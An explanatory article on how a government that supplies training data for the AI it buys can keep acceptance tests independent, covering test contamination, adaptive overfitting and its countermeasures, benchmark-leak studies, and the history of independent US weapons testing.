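# Keeping acceptance tests independent when a government supplies the training data for the AI it buys

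## What changes when a government both trains and tests the AI it buys?

A government uses an acceptance test to decide whether to take, pay for or start using an AI system. Most such systems learn their task from examples, and for much government work only the government has the examples. So the buying agency often gives the company data to train on (buyer-supplied data) and later tests the product on data from the same source. This is practical and sometimes unavoidable, but it can produce a good score for a system that will do badly in use.

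A purchase of this kind involves a buyer, a vendor and a tester. The buyer is the agency that wants the system. Its program office manages the purchase, and the office's superiors judge it by the purchase's progress. The vendor builds the system or adapts an existing one, and the tester measures how well it works. One organisation can fill more than one role, as when a program office runs its own tests or a vendor assesses its own product and gives the buyer the results. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), contracts from July 2025 had OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI build AI prototypes for the US military and also forecast the risks of future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, told the outlet that trusting companies to report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest.

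### Training, validation and test data

Suppose an army wants software that picks out trucks in aerial photographs. Its staff collect 10,000 photographs and label each one "truck" or "no truck". The vendor uses 8,000 of them as the training set. A training program feeds the model a photograph, compares the model's output with the label, and changes the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands of times.

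Another 1,000 photographs make up the validation set. The model does not learn from these directly, but the vendor uses its scores on them to make choices, such as when to stop training, which version to keep, and how confident the software must be before it reports a truck. The last 1,000 are the test set, which the tester uses after the vendor has made all those choices.

The data is split because the army wants software that generalises, meaning that it gives right answers on new photographs. The army already knows which of its old ones show trucks. A program that merely stored the 8,000 training photographs with their labels would score 100% on them and be useless on any others. Real models do learn general patterns, but they also pick up coincidences in the training set. If most of the trucks in it stood on one sunny airfield, the model may have learned to recognise the airfield. The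 validation score also tends to be too high, because the vendor kept the version that did best on those 1,000 photographs, and part of its lead was luck. Only photographs used neither to train the model nor to choose the version give a fair estimate of its accuracy.

*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, says that a testing set should be large enough to give statistically meaningful results and should represent the data set as a whole. If the software is right on a share *p* of *n* independent photographs, the standard error of that share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which shrinks as *n* grows. For a score of 90% on 1,000 photographs, the standard error is just under one percentage point, so the true rate probably lies within about two points of the score.

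Making the test set representative is harder. A test set drawn at random from the 10,000 photographs represents those photographs, but not necessarily the conditions in which the AI will be used. If they all come from one summer exercise in a desert, a score of 90% is good evidence of how the AI performs on summer photographs of that desert, but weak evidence of how it would perform in a forest in winter. Adding photographs from the same exercise would narrow the margin of error but would not make the test set more representative of other conditions.

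Tests also differ by purpose. Developmental testing takes place while the vendor is still building the software, so vendor and buyer can look together at the trucks it missed and work out why. Operational testing checks whether ordinary analysts find more trucks with the software than without it, while working with a live feed, bad weather and their usual deadlines. Any test can serve as an acceptance test if the buyer's decision depends on it. A careless buyer could therefore accept the truck software based on a developmental test whose photographs the vendor had already studied.

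An agency may also have to decide more than once whether to accept an AI system. Officials told GAO that they often buy AI as a continuing service, and GAO found that such systems need ongoing assessment because their performance can change. Guidance from the White House budget office encourages agencies to test proposed systems before awarding a contract and again throughout the purchase. Each round of testing needs data that the vendor has not already used.

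### Why the government supplies the data

A company can buy commercial satellite images or collect photographs from the public internet, but it cannot gather drone video of a war zone, a national archive of airport luggage scans, or years of benefit claims with the decisions attached. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Cameron Stanley (2026), head of the Pentagon's AI office, told a House subcommittee that the military brings "operational data at scale" to its dealings with industry, and that no private actor can replicate it.

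Civilian agencies are in a similar position. GAO reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs has acquired software to analyse benefit claims and to find signs of suicidal thoughts in veterans' survey responses. Some officials running the more established AI purchases told GAO that the government should care more about owning the data than about acquiring the algorithms.

Project Maven is the best-known military case. The Pentagon began it in 2017, when, as Stanley recounts, intelligence analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days watching the military's own drone video. Maven's engineers thought that computer-vision models could search the video and alert an analyst when something of interest appeared. The Maven team also placed engineers alongside the troops to study their work and understand their data, so the builders learned first-hand how the models would be used. The Maven Smart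 System, which grew out of the project, now has more than 50,000 users. Stanley does not say in the statement who labelled the original video, or how anyone tested the models on video they had not been trained on.

Officials of the Maven program at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told GAO that they had trouble deciding, before awarding contracts, which data and intellectual-property rights they would need to keep later competition open. They held a two-day meeting on the question with lawyers and contracting staff and still wanted more training afterwards. A buyer that doesn't obtain the necessary rights could also be unable to pass material to an outside tester. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had a similar problem when it could not share the outputs of its damage-assessment software with federal and state partners, because it had not obtained the rights when it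 awarded the contract.

The Army's Project Linchpin, which sets up shared infrastructure for building and running AI, divides the work differently. GAO lists infrastructure licences and a contract for test and evaluation services among the project's purchases. A separate testing contract makes the tester somewhat independent of the companies that build the models, but less independent of the project itself if the project pays them both. GAO does not describe how the Army passes data to Linchpin's vendors or what it withholds from them, and those details would determine how independent the tests are.

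### The plan to train on classified data

In March 2026 *MIT Technology Review* reported, citing a defence official, that the Pentagon was discussing letting AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's summary, *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the training would use a copy of a model and take place in accredited data centres. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* named OpenAI and xAI as the likely participants.

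Training models on secret government documents would be a real change. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (Erik German, 2026) explains that secure government systems at the time mostly kept such documents in a separate library. When a user asked a question, the software looked up the relevant passages and passed them to the model, which did not learn from them. The main worry about training on these documents is secrecy, because a model trained on everything might reveal to an Iraq analyst what only a China analyst should know. Training also affects testing, because a tester can remove a document from a library before a test, but nobody can reliably remove it from a model that has trained on it.

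The official also said that the Pentagon would measure how well models performed with unclassified data, such as commercial satellite imagery, before the classified training began. That is a sensible first step, since without a starting measurement nobody could tell whether the classified data had helped. But to find out how much a model improved on classified work, the Pentagon would also need classified test items, which it would have to set aside before the training started.

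It is not publicly known whether the plan went ahead. The closest evidence is Stanley's testimony of May 2026, which does not mention the plan by name. Stanley described future national computing centres, each drawing 100 megawatts or more, that would train the largest models on "national scale classified datasets". Smaller regional centres would fine-tune models, meaning train them further on specialised data, for example to recognise the military equipment found in the Indo-Pacific. So the Pentagon still aimed to train models on classified data two months after the report, and it was working with industry to use existing computing capacity in the meantime. Stanley did not say that any training on classified data had begun.

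Later announcements mostly concern the use of models. *Pentagon makes agreements with 8 companies to add AI to classified networks* (Washington Technology, 2026) covers deployment, and Fortune (2026) reports that data received by the military edition of ChatGPT for unclassified work is not used for training. An official told Brandi Vincent that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work from Anthropic's models to other companies' models (*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). The public may not learn much more soon. Vincent's *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026) reports that in November, after the Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office, experts urged it to share more information, as its predecessor had done.

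### The central conflict

A good test uses data that resemble deployment, which are also the data the vendor most needs for training. The regional centres in Stanley's testimony show the difficulty. A vendor needs images of equipment in the Indo-Pacific to train a model to recognise that equipment, and a tester needs them to check whether the model can.

Suppose the army with the truck software has 10,000 photographs from its home range and only 600 from the region where it expects to operate. If it gives all 600 to the vendor, the software will probably improve, but the army can then test it only on the home range or on photographs the vendor has already used. If it withholds all 600, it can measure performance in the region to within about 2.4 percentage points (at a score of 90%), but the software will have been trained without any photographs from there. Withholding 300 widens the margin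 to about 3.4 points, and withholding 100 widens it to nearly 6.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the photographs are independent. Twenty frames from one drone pass provide an amount of information closer to that of one independent photograph than of twenty. The cases that matter most may also be rare. If only 20 of the test photographs show a camouflaged truck and the software finds 18, the score is again 90%, but the margin of error is now about 13 points either way.

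Data needed for testing can end up in training even when everyone acts in good faith. The vendor wants the data to improve the product, and the program office wants a better product. Handing over one more batch quickly improves the software's performance, but it also makes the test less informative, which is much harder to notice.

### How such a test can fail

The most obvious failure is contamination, in which test items, or close copies of them, get into the data that the vendor uses for development. Somebody might send the vendor a whole folder of photographs that includes the test set, or split a video at random so that neighbouring frames end up in both the development and test data. The July 2025 contracts that The Intercept obtained approved the four companies to receive information that could include "benchmarks datasets for DoD use cases". A benchmark is a standard set of tasks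 for scoring models. The provision is not evidence that any company trained on an acceptance test, and there may be good reasons to share a benchmark during development. But if the Pentagon later used the same items to decide whether to field a model, the score would no longer show how the model handles unseen cases. Outsiders can do little to check this, since the Pentagon's AI office was not fully open with DefenseScoop, a trade news site, about whether and how it had vetted the four companies' models before the awards.

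A vendor can also tune its system to known test conditions without seeing any test items. If it knows that the army will test over one range, in daylight, with three types of truck, its engineers will sensibly work on those trucks in that light. A vendor that adjusts its software after every score will also slowly fit it to the test set, which is called adaptive overfitting. Close contact between builders and users makes the test conditions easier to learn. An amendment to OpenAI's contract in February 2026 provided for company engineers to work inside the military, much as Maven's engineers had done. This probably makes the software more useful, but it also means that the tester has to vary the conditions in ways those engineers cannot predict, as well as keep the test photographs secret.

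Finally, the buyer itself may want the system to pass. A program office that needs to show progress can choose easy test items, set a low pass mark, or not test at all, and keeping the test set secret prevents none of this. Stanley told Congress that military operations under way since February were proving the value of AI, and that the question was no longer "whether it works" but how to extend it to three million users. As evidence, the testimony said that the systems had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets and had cut the time that targeting takes. Those are measures of use and speed, and the statement gives no error rate. Civilian agencies can also face pressure. FEMA officials who were buying AI to help local communities write disaster plans told GAO that they could not meet their deadlines by awarding a new contract. They used an existing one, and under its terms they could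 not require the vendor to test after the award.

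## How far can leaked test data mislead a buyer?

When some test items have reached the vendor, the score averages the system's accuracy on items it has met before with its accuracy on new ones. Only its accuracy on new items matters to the buyer. If *c* is the share of the test that has leaked, then:

measured accuracy = *c* × accuracy on leaked items + (1 − *c*) × accuracy on unseen items

Suppose the army tests its truck software on 2,000 photographs and will accept it if it is right on at least 88% of them. The software is right on 84% of photographs it was not trained on, so it should fail. But 600 of the test photographs (30%) were in a folder that the vendor used for training, and the software is right on 99% of those. Its measured accuracy is 0.3 × 99 + 0.7 × 84 = 88.5%, so it passes.

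The gap is too large to be due to chance. Software with a true accuracy of 84% would normally score between 82.4% and 85.6% on a clean test of 2,000 photographs, and would reach 88% less than once in a million tries. But the army would see only a score of 88.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 87.1% to 89.9%, and might conclude that the true rate is at least 87%. The interval allows for the luck of which photographs ended up in the test, but not for leaks. With 20,000 photographs, 30% of them leaked, the army would get an even narrower interval around the same wrong number.

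A leak raises a system's score by *c* times the difference between its accuracy on leaked items and its accuracy on unleaked ones, so it helps a weak system more than a strong one. The table assumes 99% accuracy on leaked items.

| Share of test leaked | Score if 84% accurate on unseen items | Score if 95% accurate on unseen items |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0% | 95.0% |
| 10% | 85.5% | 95.4% |
| 20% | 87.0% | 95.8% |
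| 30% | 88.5% | 96.2% |
| 50% | 91.5% | 97.0% |

The weaker system reaches the pass mark once about 27% of the test (534 photographs) has leaked. A smaller leak can still mislead the buyer if it is concentrated in one kind of photograph. If the test has 100 photographs taken in snow and all of them leak, that is only 5% of the test and the overall score may rise by a point or two, but the score for snow no longer measures how well the system handles new photographs taken in snow.

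If the tester can identify the leaked photographs, they can drop them and score the other 1,400, which gives 84% with a margin of about two points. If the tester knows only roughly how many leaked, they can use the formula to estimate the true accuracy from the score, but the result depends heavily on the guess. A score of 88.5% implies a true accuracy of 87.3% if a tenth of the test leaked and 84% if three tenths did. The model may also get some leaked items wrong. If a photograph appeared only once among millions in its training data, the model may do hardly better on it than on a new one.

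### Learning from scores alone

Adaptive overfitting can happen even when no test item has leaked, because each score the army reports gives the vendor a little information about the right answers. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) takes the strict view that a test set is no longer a true test set once a developer has learned anything from it. It suggests keeping several test sets and using each one for validation after its round of testing.

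How much the vendor can gain depends on whether it sees scores while it is still making choices. Suppose first that it builds *k* systems before seeing any scores, and the army tests them all on the same *n* photographs. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that any one score is off by more than ε to 2exp(−2ε²*n*). For *k* systems, the probability that at least one score is off by that much is at most *k* times as large. Setting this limit equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives a largest error of

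ε = √(ln(2*k*/δ) / 2*n*)

With 100 systems, 2,000 photographs and δ = 0.05, the limit is 4.6 percentage points, so there is at least a 95% chance that none of the hundred scores is off by more than that. The limit grows very slowly with the number of systems, reaching 5.7 points for 10,000.

This reasoning fails when the vendor designs each system after seeing the earlier scores, because the systems are then no longer independent of the test photographs. The error can now grow in proportion to √(*k*/*n*). Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrated this with an attack that requires no skill at recognising anything:

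1. The attacker submits *k* sets of answers chosen by coin flips. Each set is right about half the time, some slightly more and some slightly less.
2. The attacker keeps the sets that scored at least 50% and throws away the rest.
3. For each test item, the attacker's final answer is the majority vote of the sets that remain.

Each remaining set of answers matches the hidden ones slightly more often than chance, and a majority vote combines these small advantages into a larger one. By a rough calculation, the final score on a test of 2,000 yes-or-no questions would be about 55% after 100 submissions and 65% after 1,000. On new questions, the same method would be right half the time. For 1,000 systems fixed in advance, the largest error would be about 5 points, a third of the 15-point error the attack produces with 1,000 submissions.

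The attack works if the tester reports scores to within about 1/√*n*, which is 2.2 percentage points for a test of 2,000 items. Most testers would report them more precisely than that. The attack could also work when the army runs the vendor's software privately, since the program could compute its "random" answer from the pixels of each photograph. Honest engineers also keep and combine the changes that scored well, so a weaker version of the same effect can arise without any intent to cheat.

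### Giving the vendor less information

Blum and Hardt designed their method, the Ladder, for machine-learning contests, where a public leaderboard shows each team's best score. When a team submits a new system, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded, only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it shows the old score again. The team therefore learns nothing from small changes in score, which are mostly luck, and it can learn something new only a limited number of times, because a score can rise by that margin only so many times before it reaches 100%.

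In theory, if a team makes *k* submissions to a test with *n* items, the Ladder's error grows no faster than (log *k*/*n*)^(1/3), so even a huge number of submissions does limited harm. That guarantee is weak for small tests. With 100 submissions and 2,000 items, the expression equals 0.13, or 13 percentage points, before it is multiplied by an unstated constant. The method did much better in practice. Blum and Hardt simulated their attack on 4,000 hidden answers, using a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin with a statistical test. The ordinary leaderboard soon became badly misleading, while the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected from chance. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a photo-quality contest, and the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as the original leaderboard.

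*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a flaw in the Ladder that causes severe overfitting when the test set is small, as a government's often is. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. A vendor that submitted versions through several subcontractors would have an advantage like that of a participant with several accounts.

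Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a different method, the reusable holdout, where "holdout" means test data kept back from training. With the truck software, the vendor would ask how accurate its latest version is, and the tester would privately compute the accuracy on both the training photographs and the holdout. If the two figures are close, say within one point, the tester reports only the training figure, so the vendor learns almost nothing about the holdout. If they are further apart, the tester reports the holdout figure with random noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. When the budget is gone, the tester stops answering. The tester also adds noise to the one-point threshold so that the vendor cannot work out its exact value.

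The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without revealing much about any individual record. If no single photograph affects the tester's answers much, the vendor cannot use those answers to fit its software to particular photographs. The vendor can ask a huge number of questions as long as few of them use up the budget. The budget can also be large, because the number of times a tester can use the holdout grows roughly as the square of the holdout's size, as Hardt (2015) explains in *The reusable holdout*.

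Dwork and colleagues tested the reusable holdout on random data. They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes-or-no label, so no method could predict the labels better than a coin flip. A simulated analyst picked the attributes that seemed to correlate with the label in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its measured accuracy on the ordinary holdout was over 63%. With the reusable holdout, the analyst got an estimate within about four points of the true 50%. The experiment used less noise than the mathematical guarantee requires, so it is evidence that the method can work but does not demonstrate the guarantee.

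A government that supplies the training data is well placed to use this method, because it can compute both figures itself. However, many modern models score close to 100% on their training data, so the two figures would nearly always differ and almost every question would use up some of the budget. The tester could instead compare the holdout with a separate validation set, since the proof allows any additional data set in place of the training data. A simpler option is the mechanism in *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which reveals even less because it answers only yes or no.

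### How much scores have risen in practice

The formulas describe the possible effects of leaked test data. To measure those effects in practice, researchers have mostly compared scores on an old test with scores on a new one.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had used intensively for almost a decade. They took new images from the original sources, labelled them according to the original instructions, and tested existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model in one of their comparisons dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%.

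Recht and colleagues concluded that models scored lower on the new tests probably because the new images were slightly harder, rather than because a decade of research had overfitted to the old ones. Overfitting would have inflated the newest models' scores most, so those models should have fallen furthest. Instead the ranking barely changed, and each point of improvement on the old ImageNet test corresponded to 1.1 points on the new one (1.7 for CIFAR-10). To test this explanation, they built three new ImageNet test sets from the same pool of images, varying only how consistently paid workers had to agree that an image showed the right object. All the labels were correct, yet average accuracy differed by about 14 points between the easiest and hardest sets. They could not rule out that reusing the old test had inflated every model's score by the same amount, which would leave the ranking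 unchanged.

An army with a pass mark of 88% can use a preserved ranking to see which of two products is better, but not whether either is good enough. The study also suggests caution in accusing vendors. A vendor whose score falls by ten points on a new test may have done nothing wrong, because the staff may have chosen harder photographs for that test.

Machine-learning contests on the website Kaggle avoid this problem. Kaggle usually splits a test set at random into a public part, which produces scores during the contest, and a private part, which decides the winner. The two parts should be equally difficult, so a higher score on the public part suggests overfitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. It found little sign of overfitting, and even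 among the top submissions the effect was typically under one percentage point of accuracy.

The exceptions mostly had very small test sets or badly divided ones. One contest had 400 public test items and 100 private ones. Another used brain recordings from seven people and did not divide them at random. Based on the contests scored on accuracy, the researchers suggested 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for protection against adaptive overfitting, five times as many as in the army's test.

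More recent evidence on tuning is a little less reassuring. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examines automated searches for a learning program's best settings. A search overtunes when it ends up with settings that score better on the validation data but do worse on new data than settings it had already found. About 40% of the searches overtuned to some degree, and neural networks were among the methods more prone to it.

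The risk from leaked test items grew when companies began training language models on text from across the internet, including published tests and their answers. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on GSM8k, a public set of school mathematics problems. They paid people to write 1,205 new problems in the same style, without help from a language model. Other people could barely tell the two sets apart and solved slightly more of the new problems in fifteen minutes, so the new set was probably no harder.

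Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. Models that were more likely to generate the old problems word for word also tended to show larger drops, which suggests partial memorisation. But the leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets. Zhang and colleagues thought this was more likely because the models could solve such problems whether or not they had seen them than because developers had kept the test out of the training data. This fits the mixture formula, under which a model that gets 95% of new problems right can gain at most five points from a leak. By mid-2024 the best models scored that high on GSM8k, so the test could no longer reveal much contamination in them.

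The problem returned with harder tests. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from real open-source projects, and for a time most leading AI companies reported their scores on it. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had created this version of the benchmark, stopped reporting its scores and advised others to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

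One was contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three other models, GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, over up to fifteen turns per task. Each could reproduce the original programmer's fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's identification number. OpenAI had first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's staff considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting that the instructions never mentioned, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the setting from the project's release notes.

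The other reason was faulty tests. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model had often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Many had tests that rejected correct solutions. Contamination helps more on such tasks, because a model that remembers the original fix can satisfy a requirement that nobody could work out from the instructions. OpenAI found that leading models had seen parts of the test, and that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training. It did not estimate how many points this added to their overall scores.

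OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in which it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination, but it later withdrew that recommendation as well. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of its tasks were broken. Some tests rejected correct work and others accepted incomplete work. A buyer that rushes to replace a leaked test could easily end up with a similar problem.

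### Would a single vendor overfit more?

There are several explanations for why reused tests have held up better than the theory allows. Only some apply to a government buying from one vendor.

One explanation is that models resemble each other. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. When a new model makes nearly the same mistakes as the last one, testing it adds few new chances of a lucky score. This probably applies even more strongly to successive versions of one company's product. Similarity doesn't protect against leaked items, though, because a version trained on leaked photographs will differ from earlier versions on those photographs.

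Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers often follow something like the Ladder without meaning to, checking only whether a new system clearly beats the previous best. A vendor working closely with the army may learn much more than that. If the army's acceptance test reuses photographs from developmental testing, the vendor has already studied the test items, and the mathematics of reused scores no longer applies.

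The number of categories and the number of images in the test also matter. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) shows that reported scores are harder to exploit when a test has more categories. ImageNet has 1,000, while a test with only two, such as "truck" or "no truck", is the easiest to exploit. Mania and colleagues calculated that with the 50,000 images in the ImageNet test they studied, someone could test more than 250,000 models fixed in advance and still have a 95% chance that every score was within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. With 2,000 images, the margin of error for even a single model of the same accuracy is nearly two percentage points.

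The biggest difference between a Kaggle contestant and a vendor is probably the incentive. A Kaggle contestant gains nothing by overfitting to the public score, because the private test decides who wins. A vendor whose payment depends on a test it has already taken several times has a reason to do whatever raises that score. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that many lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard did substantially worse on the new problems, which suggested that their developers had worked to raise the GSM8k score rather than to improve the models' reasoning. Those developers were competing only for a place in a ranking, and none of these studies looked at a vendor with a government contract at stake.

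A pass mark makes small effects matter more. Suppose the truck software's true accuracy is 87%, one point below the pass mark of 88%. On a clean test of 2,000 photographs, it has roughly a 10% chance of passing by luck. If the vendor can try ten equally good versions and needs only one to pass, the chance rises to more than 60% if their errors are independent. The versions would actually share many errors, so the chance would be lower than that, but still higher than for a single attempt. This happens even if nobody has seen a test photograph or tried to learn from the scores. For software with a true accuracy of 84%, retries alone would almost never be enough, and a pass would point to a leak, deliberate use of the scores, or a test that was too easy.

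## How did weapons testing become independent of buyers and builders, and how independent is it now?

Buyers wanted their purchases to pass tests long before they bought AI. In the 1960s the people who tested an American weapon often belonged to the organisation developing it, which could lose its budget over a bad result. Between 1970 and 1986 the Pentagon and Congress gradually gave control of the most important tests to people with less to lose from a failure. Since May 2025 the Pentagon has sharply cut the office that oversees those tests.

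### The M16 and the 1970 panel

The usual example of what went wrong is the M16 rifle, which American troops carried in Vietnam despite known problems with jamming and ammunition. In Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*, Greg Williams of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, traces the Pentagon's testing office to stories of soldiers and Marines dying with M16s in their hands.

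Part of the trouble was a new gunpowder that made the rifle fire faster than the Army's specification allowed. Colt, the manufacturer, could not be sure that its rifles would pass the acceptance test with it. A House subcommittee learned in 1967 that the Army had let Colt use the old powder for the test while sending cartridges with the new powder to Vietnam. Nobody had to falsify a score, because the test used ammunition that many soldiers did not have.

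The Blue Ribbon Defense Panel, a group of outside experts led by the insurance executive Gilbert Fitzhugh, reviewed the whole Pentagon and reported in July 1970. It thought the services were reasonably good at checking whether equipment met its technical specifications, but bad at finding out whether ordinary troops could use it in combat. It also found that the Pentagon had no effective way to test equipment that several services would use together. The panel recommended a separate Defense Test Agency, which would review the design of tests and run some of them itself.

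Instead of creating that agency, Deputy Defense Secretary David Packard told each service in 1971 to have its operational tests run by an organisation separate from the weapon's developer. A deputy in the Pentagon's research and engineering office would oversee the tests. This made testers more independent of developers within each service, but the overseer still worked for the official in charge of developing weapons.

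Congress removed that conflict in 1983 by creating the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. The Senate backed the new office by 91 votes to 5, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). The Pentagon had opposed it, and the first director, John Krings, a former test pilot, did not start until 1985.

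### The Sergeant York gun

Warren and Norcross list test failures of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun among the scandals that led to the 1983 law. The gun was already in trouble by then, but the tests that ended the program took place in 1985, so the gun was also an early trial of the new arrangements.

The Sergeant York was built to protect tanks from low-flying aircraft and helicopters, with two 40-millimetre guns on a tank chassis and a radar adapted from the F-16 fighter. The Army chose Ford Aerospace's design in 1981 and, to save time, started buying production guns before it had finished testing them. At a demonstration in 1982, the turret reportedly swung round towards the guests' stand.

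In 1985 the Army's operational test agency ran mock battles at Fort Hunter Liggett in California, where soldiers used the guns to fire simulated shots at real aircraft, including helicopters. Live firing at drones followed at White Sands in New Mexico. The Army therefore still controlled the test conditions, but Krings's office watched the tests and reported on them separately, and Congress had made further funding depend on the results.

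Journalists accused the Army of rigging some of the live firing. The target drones carried reflectors that made them easier for the radar to find, and range staff blew some of them up by remote control after the gun had fired. The explosions are poor evidence of fraud, because safety staff have to destroy a damaged drone that could fly off the range. The reflectors are a better reason for doubt. A small drone may need some to look like a full-sized aircraft on radar, but too many make it easier to detect than a real aircraft, and whoever sets up the drone decides how many it carries.

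Krings's conclusions did not depend on the allegations. He told Congress that the Sergeant York was better than the older Vulcan gun but did not adequately protect troops in the simulated battles and was out of action too often. By then Soviet helicopters could also fire from beyond the Sergeant York's range. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the program in August 1985, after the Army had spent about $1.8 billion on it.

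The Sergeant York gun failed because the testers asked whether it could do its job against the enemy of 1985. It would have passed if the Army had only asked whether it was better than the old gun. Similarly, software that detects trucks can perform better than last year's version and still miss too many trucks.

### The Bradley and its ammunition

The dispute over the Bradley was about what counted as a fair test. The Bradley is an armoured vehicle that carries infantry into battle along with fuel, cannon shells and anti-tank missiles. James Burton, an Air Force colonel in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, helped set up a live-fire test program in 1984. He wanted the Army to fire Soviet-type weapons at Bradleys loaded as they would be in combat, to see what would happen to the people inside.

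The Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory ran the tests, so the Army decided what was in the vehicles and strongly influenced where the shots landed. Burton alleged that the laboratory made the results look better than they should have by putting water in fuel tanks, replacing live ammunition with inert rounds, and choosing aim points that kept shots away from the ammunition.

The Army fired at vehicles carrying inert ammunition. It argued that if a fully loaded Bradley explodes, engineers lose an expensive vehicle and may learn little about which part failed. They can learn more by testing one kind of damage at a time and combining the results in a computer model. That is a reasonable plan for developmental testing, but it doesn't directly show how often a hit would kill the crew, and the model's accuracy is limited by its assumptions about explosions that nobody has tested.

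The tests don't show whether the Army meant to mislead anyone. Burton's account is better known because he told it in his memoir, *The Pentagon Wars* (1993), which was made into a satirical film. He retired in 1986 rather than accept a transfer. After Congress intervened, the Army fired at loaded vehicles, and it gave later Bradleys more armour and internal liners to catch flying fragments. In 1986 Congress also required by law that major weapons undergo realistic live-fire testing.

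Burton and the Army argued about what to put in the test vehicles, not about the calculations. A buyer of AI can have the same kind of argument about whether a test set should include blurred photographs.

### What the law requires

The main rules are in sections 139, 4171 and 4172 of Title 10 of the US Code. Section 139 sets out the director's position. The president nominates the director and the Senate confirms the choice, which by law must be made "without regard to political affiliation". The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Dr. Amy Henninger* quotes that phrase to the present director. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the section, the director can speak to the Secretary of Defense without anyone else's approval, send observers to tests, and see the services' records and data. The director must also send Congress an annual report, and may advise on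 developmental testing but not run it, which keeps the director from having to judge a weapon that their own office helped to fix.

For a major weapons program, the process under section 4171 works like this:

1. The service plans an operational test. It cannot start the test until the director has approved the plan in writing, including the money for it.
2. The service's test agency runs the test in realistic conditions with typical military users. Computer modelling or simulation alone does not count.
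3. The director analyses the results and reports on two questions: whether the test was adequate, and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.
4. The report goes to the Secretary of Defense and the defence committees of Congress. Until they have it, the Pentagon may not decide to go beyond low-rate production, a small first batch that supplies weapons for testing and gets the factory started.

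The director's approval of the plan is probably the most useful of these powers. An overseer who had to approve the plan could have asked which gunpowder the troops would get for the M16, while one who saw only the results could have done little about the Army's choice.

The director cannot veto production, however. The law requires a report before full-rate production, but the Secretary can still approve production of a weapon that the director has found ineffective. The director has influence because Congress, which pays for the weapons, reads the same report.

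The services run most of the tests, not the director's office. Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a research organisation, told Responsible Statecraft that the military personnel who carry them out "ultimately answer to the service". So the system depends heavily on the director's staff having enough time and expertise to notice when a service has made a test too easy.

Section 4171 also bars employees of the company whose system is under test from helping to conduct the operational test of a major program, except in jobs the Pentagon plans to have them do in combat as well. A company that has helped develop the system may not help decide what data the testers collect or how they judge the system's performance. Section 4172 addresses the Bradley problem by requiring testers to fire at a vehicle "configured for combat", meaning loaded with the fuel, explosives and other dangerous materials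 it would normally carry. The Secretary can waive this full test, but only by certifying to Congress that it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical.

These rules would only partly protect a test of AI. The exception for contractors who will support a system in combat could cover many AI vendors, since companies often run and update their own models. OpenAI's contract already provides for its engineers to work inside the military. More importantly, the rules address only the influence a contractor gains by being present at a test or helping to design it. A vendor that has trained its software on photographs from the same flights as the test photographs has an advantage even if none of its employees is involved in the test. The director could raise this when reviewing the plan, but the three sections do not require the Pentagon to keep test data separate from training data. The Pentagon's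 manual on testing AI deals with data more directly.

Many AI purchases are also not major weapons programs. A prototype agreement or a software subscription may never reach a formal decision about full-rate production. If it doesn't, the rule that delays production until the director has reported has no effect.

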